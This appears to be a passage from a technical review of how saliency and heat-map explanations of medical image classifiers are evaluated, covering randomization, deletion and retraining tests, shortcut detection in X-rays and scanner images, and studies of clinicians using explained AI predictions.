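where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, a covariance of 0.8 gives 0.80 and a covariance of zero gives 0.005. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so they look like an excellent result. A method with noisy maps therefore gets a better score than one with clean maps, even if both depend equally on the weights.

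Randomizing the top layers also changes the network less than one might expect. In ResNets, skip connections carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should hardly change.

Strong activations also tend to persist through random layers. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are ten times as strong, and both groups feed a unit with random weights. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group contributes more only about 3% of the time. Locations with strong activations in the last trained layer therefore usually dominate the output, whatever random weights the layers above have.

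Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should depend on the weights. They recommend the test as a yes-or-no check but object to using it to rank methods by how much their maps change. Their objection seems right, since nobody knows how much a faithful map should change.

### Repairs to the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two repairs. One averages the maps over several slightly altered copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. However, the test then evaluates the averaged map rather than the one a doctor would see.

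The other repair drops the comparison between maps. It measures how complex each map is by the entropy of its values, and asks whether complexity rises when the whole network is random. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite images, gives the formula:

(entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

A map whose entropy rises from 2 to 3 bits scores 0.5. This score avoids using structural similarity, but entropy ignores where the values are. If randomization moved all the heat from the lung to the shoulder without changing the distribution of values, the score would be zero.

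Studies from 2026 still differ in how they measure the change. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses rank correlation and leaves out structural similarity because of Binder and colleagues' objections. LIME and Kernel SHAP gave constant maps on a fully random ResNet-50. Rank correlation is undefined for constant maps, so the study counts their similarity as zero.

*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much the measures can disagree. The map built into its image transformer had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the map from a network with random weights, which alone would suggest a clear failure. But the rank correlation was negative, and the overlap between the highest-valued tenths of the two maps was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose values are positive and fairly even. For example, the maps 5, 6, 5, 6 and 6, 5, 6, 5 have a cosine similarity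 of 0.98, although they rank the cells in opposite order.

### A pass on pictures of heart traces

*X-Beat* (Tahsin, Adarbah and Noore, 2026) applied the test to 928 ECG images from a cardiology institute in Multan, Pakistan. Its ResNet-50 classified them as normal, abnormal heartbeat, heart attack or past heart attack with 92% accuracy. The paper compared this network's Grad-CAM maps with those of a ResNet-50 whose weights were all random.

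The mean correlation between the two maps was −0.038, and their hottest fifths had an intersection over union of 0.139. If those regions were unrelated, they would share 4% of the picture and together cover 36%, which gives 0.111, so the overlap was only slightly above chance. Tahsin and colleagues conclude that the network's training shaped the maps, which these results support. They didn't randomize the layers one at a time, so the test doesn't show which layers the maps depend on.

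Tahsin and colleagues also say that the network relied mainly on the heart trace, but the randomization test can't establish that. A network that had learned to recognize a mark in the corner would also have maps unrelated to those of a random network. They tested the location separately by masking parts of the picture. Masking the centre lowered the network's confidence by 0.599 on average, and masking the border by 0.559. The border may have contained parts of the trace, because they had already cropped the margins. Any large mask may also confuse the network.

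### Why passing is not enough

A map can pass the weight randomization test without explaining anything. As an extreme example, a program could add up all the weights of a network, use the total to seed a random number generator, and display the resulting noise. Any change in the weights would completely change the picture.

Grad-CAM passed the randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues, yet Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that it highlighted parts of a photograph that could not affect the score. The test detects only whether a map depends on the weights at all, so a method can pass it while combining the weights and activations incorrectly.

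Failing the randomization test can be more informative than passing it. If randomization clearly changes how the class scores respond to the image, and the map still doesn't change on any task, the map cannot describe how the network reached its scores. If the scores barely change or the image contains only one object, a similar map may be correct.

### Deleting pixels from an image the network has never seen

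Deletion tests keep the trained network and change the image. They remove pixels in the order the map ranks them and record how quickly the class score falls. Average Drop, which Lee and colleagues used to compare layers, is a simple version that removes pixels in a single step.

The deletion test is hard to interpret because a convolutional network needs a value for every pixel. Deleted pixels must be replaced, usually with black, grey or the average colour, and the result is an image unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the information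 needed to recognize the objects was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

In medical data, the replacement value may also have a clinical meaning. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, discuss pressure recordings of the oesophagus, where low values can mean that the normal muscle contractions are absent. Replacing pixels with zeros could therefore add a sign of disease instead of removing one. Their study is about the reference input of integrated gradients, but deletion tests have the same problem. They propose using a generated healthy version of the same patient's image as the reference. If a deletion test took its replacement values from such an image, the result would depend on how well the generator works.

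### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues responded to the problem with ROAR (remove and retrain), which works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

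If a map is good, removing the pixels it ranks highest should make accuracy fall quickly. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting, on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. Removing the pixels ranked highest by the gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy no more than removing random pixels, and often less. SmoothGrad was no better. Squaring the noisy gradients before averaging them, or taking their variance, did much better than random removal. Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM.

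The new network has learned to handle the average colour, but it is not the network that the map explains. If two areas of a scan contain the same information and the original network used only one, the new network can learn to use the other. Its accuracy then stays high even if the map correctly marked the area that the original network used.

Hooker and colleagues illustrate the difference with artificial data that has 16 inputs, only four of them informative. They ranked the uninformative inputs first and removed inputs in that order. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed the uninformative inputs without retraining, but when they retrained the model, it didn't fall until they reached the informative ones. They present this as evidence that ROAR detects a bad ranking.

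But all 16 inputs in this example shared a large noise term. A linear model can use the uninformative inputs to subtract that noise, as in the suppressor example of Wilming and colleagues. The early drop may therefore reflect inputs that the original model used. ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the data, which can differ from what a particular network relies on.

### The shape of the hole

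Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the pattern of missing pixels. If deleting the pixels a map ranks highest leaves a long hole in every photograph of a snake and a round one in every photograph of a ball, the network can tell the class from the shape of the hole. Accuracy then stays high, so a good map gets a bad score. Rong and colleagues identified this problem in 2022 and proposed ROAD (remove and debias), which replaces each missing pixel with an estimate from its neighbours plus a little noise. This makes the outline of the hole harder to detect.

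Song, Cha and Seo (2023) report in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that ROAD doesn't remove a bias towards blurry maps. They first compared two kinds of random removal, neither of which uses any information about a network, on photographs of 200 bird species. The table gives the accuracy after retraining.

| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
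| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

The network can infer a single missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a bird's head hidden by a rectangle. The random rectangle therefore scores far better as an explanation on ROAR than the scattered pixels do.

Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of several attribution methods. Blurring uses neither the image nor the network, so it can't add information about how the network works. It still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Across the unblurred maps, the smoothness of the deleted area predicted most of the variation in accuracy, with an R² between 0.82 and 0.95.

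They also prove that a map can lose all its information about the network and get a better ROAR score. Suppose the label is the value of one pixel, and a method marks that pixel for some networks and a different pixel for others. Replacing its maps with one that always marks the informative pixel improves the score, even though the new map is the same for every network.

In ROAR's defense, blurring may improve a map by averaging out noise, even though it adds no information. That could explain some of the 76 improvements, but not the advantage of the random rectangle.

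Blurring Grad-CAM's maps gave mixed results. The maps are already coarse and smooth, which also casts doubt on Grad-CAM's good scores. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM did slightly better in ROAR than the paper's own method, which produces more detailed maps. When the researchers smoothed those maps, the two methods performed about equally well.

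### Breast MRI with four kinds of deletion

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* examined how such choices affect the results on medical images. The data were 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, labelled as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, with 116 kept for testing. The network was a transformer, which divides each slice of the scan into patches and combines information from them using learned weights called attention. It was only moderately accurate, classifying 57% of test scans correctly, with an AUROC of 0.81 for malignant lesions.

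The researchers compared seven kinds of map. Last-layer attention and attention rollout use only the attention weights and don't refer to a class. Grad-SAM, gradient attention rollout and GMAR combine attention with gradients. The other two are Grad-CAM and HiResCAM.

They removed patches in steps of 5% and summarized the network's confidence by the area under the confidence curve. If confidence is 0.8 for the full scan, 0.4 with half the patches removed and 0.2 with all of them removed, the area is 0.45. A smaller area is better. They replaced the patches with a value far below the scans' normal range ("black"), a value far above it ("white"), or the lowest value in the scan. In a fourth version, attention masking, they left the patches out of the network's computation. This isn't possible with a convolutional network, because its filters require a value at every position.

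| Area under the deletion curve | Black | White | Lowest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the methods did about as well as a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse. The patches apparently disrupted the network so much that their position hardly mattered. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's area was 0.176 below that of the random order.

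Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout took the first two places with all four replacements, and the differences between them were well within the margin of error. The gap between the methods and random deletion changed most. These results support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. GMAR's position is unclear, because the study gives its area with attention masking as 0.412 in one table and about 0.445 in another.

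Other choices also changed which method ranked first, but they didn't clearly separate the top two. In an insertion test, which starts with an empty scan and restores the highest-ranked patches first, Grad-CAM did best, with an area of 0.637 compared with 0.621 for gradient attention rollout. When the researchers counted only the first 30% of deletions, gradient attention rollout came first, with 0.110 compared with 0.117. They also list patch size and the choice between the predicted and the true class as possible influences, but they didn't test either.

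The ranking changed most when class information was removed from the maps. Attention maps are the same for every class, so the researchers averaged the other maps over the three classes to make them comparable. They also used absolute gradients so that evidence for one class wouldn't cancel evidence for another. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which moved it from joint first place to last. Grad-SAM's fell from 0.412 to 0.403, which put it first, ahead of last-layer attention at 0.407. Comparing a class map with a general description of a network's activations may therefore mostly measure the value of knowing the class.

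HiResCAM's poor result doesn't contradict the proof by Draelos and Carin, which covers networks that end in one linear layer after the chosen feature maps. Grad-CAM may have scored better partly because its maps are smoother. A smoother map leads the test to delete connected patches, which leaves the network fewer neighbouring pixels from which to recover what is missing. Blurring the HiResCAM maps and repeating the test would show how much of the difference smoothness explains. The study used only one network and 116 test scans, so it is better evidence about the test than about which map to use.

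### Overlap at one cut-off

Scoring a map by its overlap with an expert's outline raises a similar problem, because the result depends on the cut-off used to turn the continuous heat into a marked area. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested this on photographs of skin lesions. A ResNet-18 classified the lesions as melanoma or not, and Aksoy compared seven kinds of map with outlines of the lesions in 500 images. The table shows the intersection over union for four of the seven, after scaling each map from 0 to 1.

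| Method | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |

XRAI adds up integrated gradients over regions of the image. LIME's score was the same at every cut-off, but it moved from fourth place at the lowest cut-off to first at the highest because the other methods marked less of the lesion as the cut-off rose.

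One method's score at a single cut-off can differ from its score over all cut-offs by more than 200 percentage points, which Aksoy describes as a change in rankings, although it is a change in score. Aksoy proposes calculating the area under the overlap curve for cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95. XRAI ranks first by this measure with 0.184, followed by LIME with 0.141. Part of the reported difference between the two kinds of score arises because the range of cut-offs is only 0.9 wide. This turns LIME's constant overlap of 0.157 into an area of 0.141, a 10% drop unrelated to the map.

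The area avoids picking a single cut-off, but giving all cut-offs equal weight is also a choice, and it favours maps with large, evenly hot regions over maps with a few strong peaks. Grad-CAM's area was 0.171 for large lesions and 0.046 for small ones, so it would rank lower on a collection with more small lesions. Aksoy also computed Grad-CAM one group of layers before the last, and the usual layer might have given a different result.

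### Choices that studies leave out

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 survey, traces many failures of attribution methods to choices that their users rarely state. It groups these choices under five questions:

- What does it mean for a feature to be absent?
- What reference does the method compare the input with?
- Along what path does it move from the reference to the input?
- Which altered inputs count as close to the original?
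- What quantity does the method pass back through the network?

Integrated gradients requires a reference input and a path, while LRP requires a rule for passing relevance back through the layers. Methods that differ in these choices can give different maps for the same prediction even when each map is calculated correctly. The survey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The survey also proposes a checklist of ten items that studies should report with their maps.

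The first two questions also apply to deletion tests, because choosing a replacement value means deciding what counts as absence. Black patches and attention masking gave such different results for breast MRI because they represent absence differently. If a study reports only a deletion score of 0.35, readers can't tell whether its map did well or no better than chance. On the breast scans, random deletion scored about 0.35 with black patches, but the same score would have been far better than random with attention masking.

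## Shortcuts in medical images that heat maps reveal or hide

A network that relies on a shortcut can do well on held-out images, because they usually contain the same shortcut as the training images. Heat maps have helped researchers find some of these networks. In an early example, Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 on photographs from an image search engine to tell doctors from nurses.

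Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses using image search results, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The network did well on validation images but reached only 82% accuracy on a test set balanced between men and women. It labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers added photographs of female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 90%, and the maps now highlighted features such as white coats and stethoscopes.

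The retraining tested the cause that the maps had suggested. Heat on a face alone would have been weak evidence, since a network may respond to a face for many reasons. This shortcut was also easy to recognize because it occupied a specific part of the photograph and viewers already knew the stereotype.

### COVID-19 detectors that recognized the source of the image

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examines shortcuts in models that detect COVID-19 from X-rays. Early in the pandemic, researchers often gathered X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so any difference between the hospitals where the images were taken helped predict the label.

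Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that researchers built a model representative of those in dozens of studies, made small changes to it, and audited hundreds of the resulting models. The AUROC was about 0.99 on held-out images from the same collections but below 0.8 on images from other hospitals, which showed that something was wrong before anyone looked at a heat map.

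To find the cause, DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, which resembles integrated gradients but averages over many reference images. The maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the laterality marker, a letter that labels the left or right side of the body.

They then trained generative networks to turn COVID-negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and the reverse. These networks changed the markers and the image borders as well as the lungs. Finally, the team edited X-rays by hand and found that the models' scores changed when they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image or moved the patient's shoulders in the image. The Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school at the University of Washington, reported that the models relied on shortcuts instead of genuine pathology.

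The edits are the strongest evidence because they show how changing one feature affects the score. The saliency maps narrowed down which features to edit, but they could not have shown how the position of the shoulders mattered, because a position, like a long PR interval, is a relation between parts of the image.

*Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) removed everything outside the lungs before classification, but concluded that a strong bias from the source of the images remained. Markers and borders were therefore only part of the problem, and a heat map that stayed inside the lungs would not have ruled out a shortcut.

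### Planted tags, stripes and blur

The researchers in these examples had reason to suspect a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would alert someone who had no such suspicion. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each experiment, the signal appeared only in images of one class. For example, the tag appeared only on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

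To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images the network had put in other classes. If the network then moved more than 85% of these images to the class with the signal, they called it spurious. They called a network normal only if this share stayed below 10% for every class and signal. They then computed heat maps with four methods and compared them using structural similarity, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

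| Maps compared (hand X-rays, hospital tag) | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Both networks on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Both networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

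The first row shows that the maps can mark a visible tag that the network uses, and the second shows that they also tend to mark it when the network does not use it. On the dog photographs, the two rows were almost equal, and the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). Heat on the tag was therefore almost no help in judging whether the network relied on it, much as with the conspicuous watermark of Clark and colleagues. With the blurred background, all four methods showed the reliance poorly, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

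The last row represents a user who has no tagged images to look at. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods give such a user no warning, but this conclusion is less secure than the others. For three of the methods, the maps from the two networks were only weakly similar, so something had changed. However, two normal networks trained from different random starts might also produce different maps, and without that comparison the similarity values are hard to interpret. Structural similarity is also biased towards clean maps, which may explain why guided backpropagation has the highest value in every row.

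*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) makes a related criticism and proposes a score for how well explanations separate spurious networks from normal ones. It found that explanations often contain substantial information about a planted shortcut, but that people often cannot perceive it. This fits the weak similarity in the last row. A program that compares many maps might detect a difference that a person looking at one map would miss.

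### What people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only one of the two groups knew that spurious signals were possible.

Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested a method that lists the most influential training images and a layer-wise method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). For TCAV, the user supplies example images of a concept, such as stripes. A linear classifier learns to separate their activations in a hidden layer from those of random images, which gives a direction for the concept. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which a small step in that direction raises the class score. If the class score rises for 80 of 100 images, the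 TCAV score is 0.8.

| Median rating | Normal network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Spurious network, not warned | Spurious network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who received a warning and used TCAV rejected the spurious network. SmoothGrad heat maps lowered the network's median rating from 4 to 3 in both groups, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so a hospital that relied on such a judgment might still install the network.

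TCAV's advantage depends on someone thinking of the right concept to test. When the researchers tested only ordinary clinical concepts, they found no significant difference between the spurious and normal networks. TCAV also had trouble with the blur. The study did not test Grad-CAM, whose coarse maps might have marked a small tag less precisely.

### Shortcuts that have no place of their own

A location map works best when the shortcut lies apart from the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) describes a harder case. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a network can detect the drain instead of the disease. The drain often lies close to the collapsed lung, and a 32-pixel cell can contain both. The researchers exposed the shortcut by excluding images with drains from two large X-ray collections, after which performance fell. Part of that fall could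 also come from losing easier cases, if patients with drains tend to have larger, more visible collapses.

Noise or contrast spread over the whole image creates a different problem, which affects even an exact map. Suppose a network with a pooling head has two channels in its last layer, each with 100 cells:

- The texture channel responds to one scanner's noise. It has the value 1 in every cell and a weight of 5, so it adds 5 to the score.
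- The lesion channel has the value 25 in four cells and 0 elsewhere. Its average is 1 and its weight is 4, so it adds 4 to the score.

Grad-CAM divides each weight by 100 and multiplies it by the cell's value. The four lesion cells get 1.05 each and the other 96 get 0.05. The cells correctly add up to 9, but on screen the lesion is bright red and everything else has less than 5% of the peak heat. Software that subtracts the smallest value before rescaling removes all the background heat. A radiologist would conclude that the network had found the lesion, although the scanner's noise contributed more to the score.

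Listing each channel's contribution would show the 5 and the 4 separately, so a layer-wise explanation can in principle reveal what the combined map hides. The user would still have to recognize that the first channel detects noise.

| Shortcut | What a heat map can show | A test of the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital tag in a corner | Heat outside the body | Remove the tag, or paste it onto other images |
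| Chest drain | Heat near the lung, where the disease would also be | Test on images without drains |
| Blurred background | Heat on the background, without the reason | Blur or sharpen the background and compare the scores |
| Scanner noise everywhere | Faint heat everywhere, or heat where the noise is strongest | Test on patients for whom scanner and disease are unrelated |

### The fingerprint of a photoacoustic scanner

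*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) examines such a shortcut in real images. In photoacoustic imaging, laser pulses make tissue emit sound waves that ultrasound sensors record. The images show how strongly the tissue absorbs light, which depends partly on the blood in it.

The researchers compared four devices of the same model. Measurements in water revealed differences in laser energy and sensor noise, and images of patients showed streaks from faulty sensors and an arc of electrical noise. They then studied 295 people scanned on two of the devices, 153 with peripheral artery disease (narrowed arteries in the legs) and 142 without it.

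A network trained to identify the device from images corrected for the known faults reached an AUROC of 1.0 on full images. On patches of tissue 3 millimetres square, about 1% of the image, its AUROC was 0.98 with six wavelengths of light and 0.74 with one. The device's signature was therefore present in the tissue regions of the images as well as in the visible streaks and arcs.

A network that can recognize the device need not use this ability to diagnose disease. To find out when it does, Bender and colleagues trained disease classifiers on selections of 96 patients, always with 48 patients per device and 48 with the disease. They varied only the correlation between the two:

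φ = (D₁H₂ − D₂H₁) / √((D₁ + H₁)(D₂ + H₂)(D₁ + D₂)(H₁ + H₂))

D₁ and H₁ are the numbers of diseased and healthy people scanned on device 1, and D₂ and H₂ are those for device 2. With 12 diseased and 36 healthy people on device 1, and 36 diseased and 12 healthy people on device 2, φ is (144 − 1,296)/2,304 = −0.5.

The classifier trained at φ = −0.5 did well on test data with the same or a stronger correlation, but did worse as the correlation weakened or reversed. A classifier trained at φ = 0 stayed stable. Bias was already evident at a correlation of 0.25. At φ = −1 or 1, predictions depended only on the device.

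Bender and colleagues did not need a new test set for every correlation. They measured sensitivity (the share of diseased people the network detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) on each device, then weighted the results:

Sensitivity(φ) = (1 + φ)/2 × sensitivity₁ + (1 − φ)/2 × sensitivity₂

Specificity(φ) = (1 − φ)/2 × specificity₁ + (1 + φ)/2 × specificity₂

Suppose a network diagnoses disease too readily in images from device 2. Its sensitivity is 0.5 on device 1 and 0.9 on device 2, while its specificity is 0.9 on device 1 and 0.5 on device 2. Sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8 on test data with φ = −0.5, and both 0.6 on test data with φ = 0.5. A hospital that tests the network only on data collected like the training data would measure 0.8 for both.

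### What the maps and the layers added

Bender and colleagues computed HiResCAM maps for the disease classifiers and averaged them over a balanced test set. At φ = 0, the maps mostly highlighted the centre, where the researchers expected healthy and diseased tissue to differ. As the correlation grew, the highlighted regions shifted to deep, noisy tissue and the area above the skin. At φ = −1, the maps consistently highlighted the arc of electrical noise.

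The heat maps did reveal a shortcut that covers much of the image, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew where the devices left visible traces, and they could subtract the average map of a network trained without the correlation. A doctor with one map from one network has neither advantage. Heat in the centre of that map would not rule out the shortcut, because the tests on small patches showed that the device can be identified from the tissue itself.

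For each hidden layer, Bender and colleagues measured how strongly its activations depended on the device and on the patient's health, on a scale from 0 to 1. In classifiers trained with little or no correlation between device and health, dependence on the device decreased in deeper layers, while dependence on health grew and eventually exceeded it. With a strong correlation, dependence on the device increased with depth. In the last layer, it exceeded dependence on health once the correlation was stronger than 0.25 in either direction.

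This comparison works even when the shortcut has no location in the image, but it requires a label for every device, so it can only confirm a shortcut that someone already suspects. Information about the device can also be present in the network without affecting the diagnosis. The early layers represented the device clearly even in the classifier trained at φ = 0, whose sensitivity and specificity did not differ significantly between the devices.

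One limitation is that the two devices were different versions of the same model, so some of the signature may come from the version. The disease was also harder to detect than the device, with an AUROC of about 0.77 compared with 1.0, which made the network unusually likely to learn the shortcut. A network trained on an easier diagnosis might tolerate a stronger correlation between device and disease without relying on the shortcut.

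### Noise in X-ray diffraction

A second case from 2026 comes from materials science. The crystals in a metal scatter X-rays in particular directions, producing bright Bragg reflections whose positions depend on the crystal structure. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* describes how Redad Mehdi and collaborators at Case Western Reserve University trained two networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal structures in a titanium alloy.

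Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and one was also pretrained on simulated diffraction patterns. After fine-tuning on 250 experimental patterns, both were highly accurate. Robustness tests and attention maps showed that the network without simulated training relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the other relied on the Bragg reflections.

A heat map is more informative here than on most medical scans because physics predicts where the reflections should be, so heat between them must come from the background. In a scan, noise lies on top of the lesion as well as around it, so heat on the lesion could mean that the network used either the lesion or the noise. The comparison also shows that a shortcut can depend on how a network learned, since both networks received the same experimental patterns.

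### Clinicians who saw the maps of a biased model

Even a heat map that marks a shortcut helps only if its reader draws the right conclusion. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomized study of 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were.

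Each participant was to judge two cases without AI and six with it. The AI was a standard model in three of the six cases and systematically biased in the other three. A random half of the participants also saw image-based explanations. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
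| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the explanations recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, a gain that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a useful benefit remains possible but a full recovery is unlikely.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This made the bias visible, and a reader could have dismissed the prediction after seeing that the heat lay on bone. But a heat map doesn't show that low bone density made the model predict pneumonia, and a clinician with little time may not ask why the bone is highlighted.

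Some later studies have found benefits, while others have found no clear effect. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not significant. The neurosurgeons completed the three conditions in sequence, so practice may also have contributed to the gains.

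*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations helped, but it included only cases where the AI's advice was correct. In such cases, anything that makes people follow the advice more often will raise their accuracy, even if it would also make them follow wrong advice.

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports a larger trial in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. They worked without AI, with AI predictions, and with predictions plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases and wrong in the rest. Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice.

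Correct AI advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with reading without AI. A reader who is right 80% of the time without AI would then be right about 88% of the time. This gain combines the effects of the prediction and the annotation. Yesil reports that readers found annotated predictions more useful than plain ones, but gives no figures for how the annotations alone changed accuracy or how they affected readers when the AI was wrong.

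## Chest X-rays at three hospitals: can a heat map warn that a finding is wrong?

Clinicians who saw the heat maps of a biased model lost almost as much accuracy as those who saw only its predictions. A heat map could still be useful if a program measured where the heat lies and warned when a finding was probably wrong. Hospitals would need such a warning most when they install a network trained elsewhere, because it may make new kinds of errors on X-rays that nobody has labelled yet. Chapagai and colleagues tested this idea at three sites with two networks, including the DenseNet-121 whose class activation map they had matched to Grad-CAM.

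### Heat maps compared with radiologists

Earlier studies mostly tested whether the heat map highlights the disease. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven methods with radiologists on X-rays from Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. A method's hit rate is the share of findings for which the hottest point of its map falls inside the first group's outline. The second group's hit rate uses the points they marked, so it measures how well radiologists agree.

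Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 did best overall, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists'. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 65.9%. Grad-CAM did worse on small findings and those with long or irregular shapes, and Saporta and colleagues suspect that its coarse grid is the cause. The network recognized support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, reliably (AUROC 0.969), but its maps usually pointed elsewhere (hit rate 0.357).

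A low hit rate can come from a faithful map of a network that uses a shortcut or from a misleading map of a good network. Saporta and colleagues call the second case a nightmare because a hospital might reject a good network.

They also found that the outlines matched better when the network was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across all findings. They suggest that heat maps may be safer to use with confident positive predictions. But their analysis included false positives, which have no true outline and therefore no overlap, so part of the correlation may just reflect that confident predictions are more often right.

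Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared eight methods with a map that does not depend on the image. They made this map by averaging the radiologists' outlines from the training and validation X-rays, and used it unchanged for every new patient. They scored each map by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map. Precision is the share of the marked pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outline that the map marks.

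| Area under the precision–recall curve | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Fixed average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

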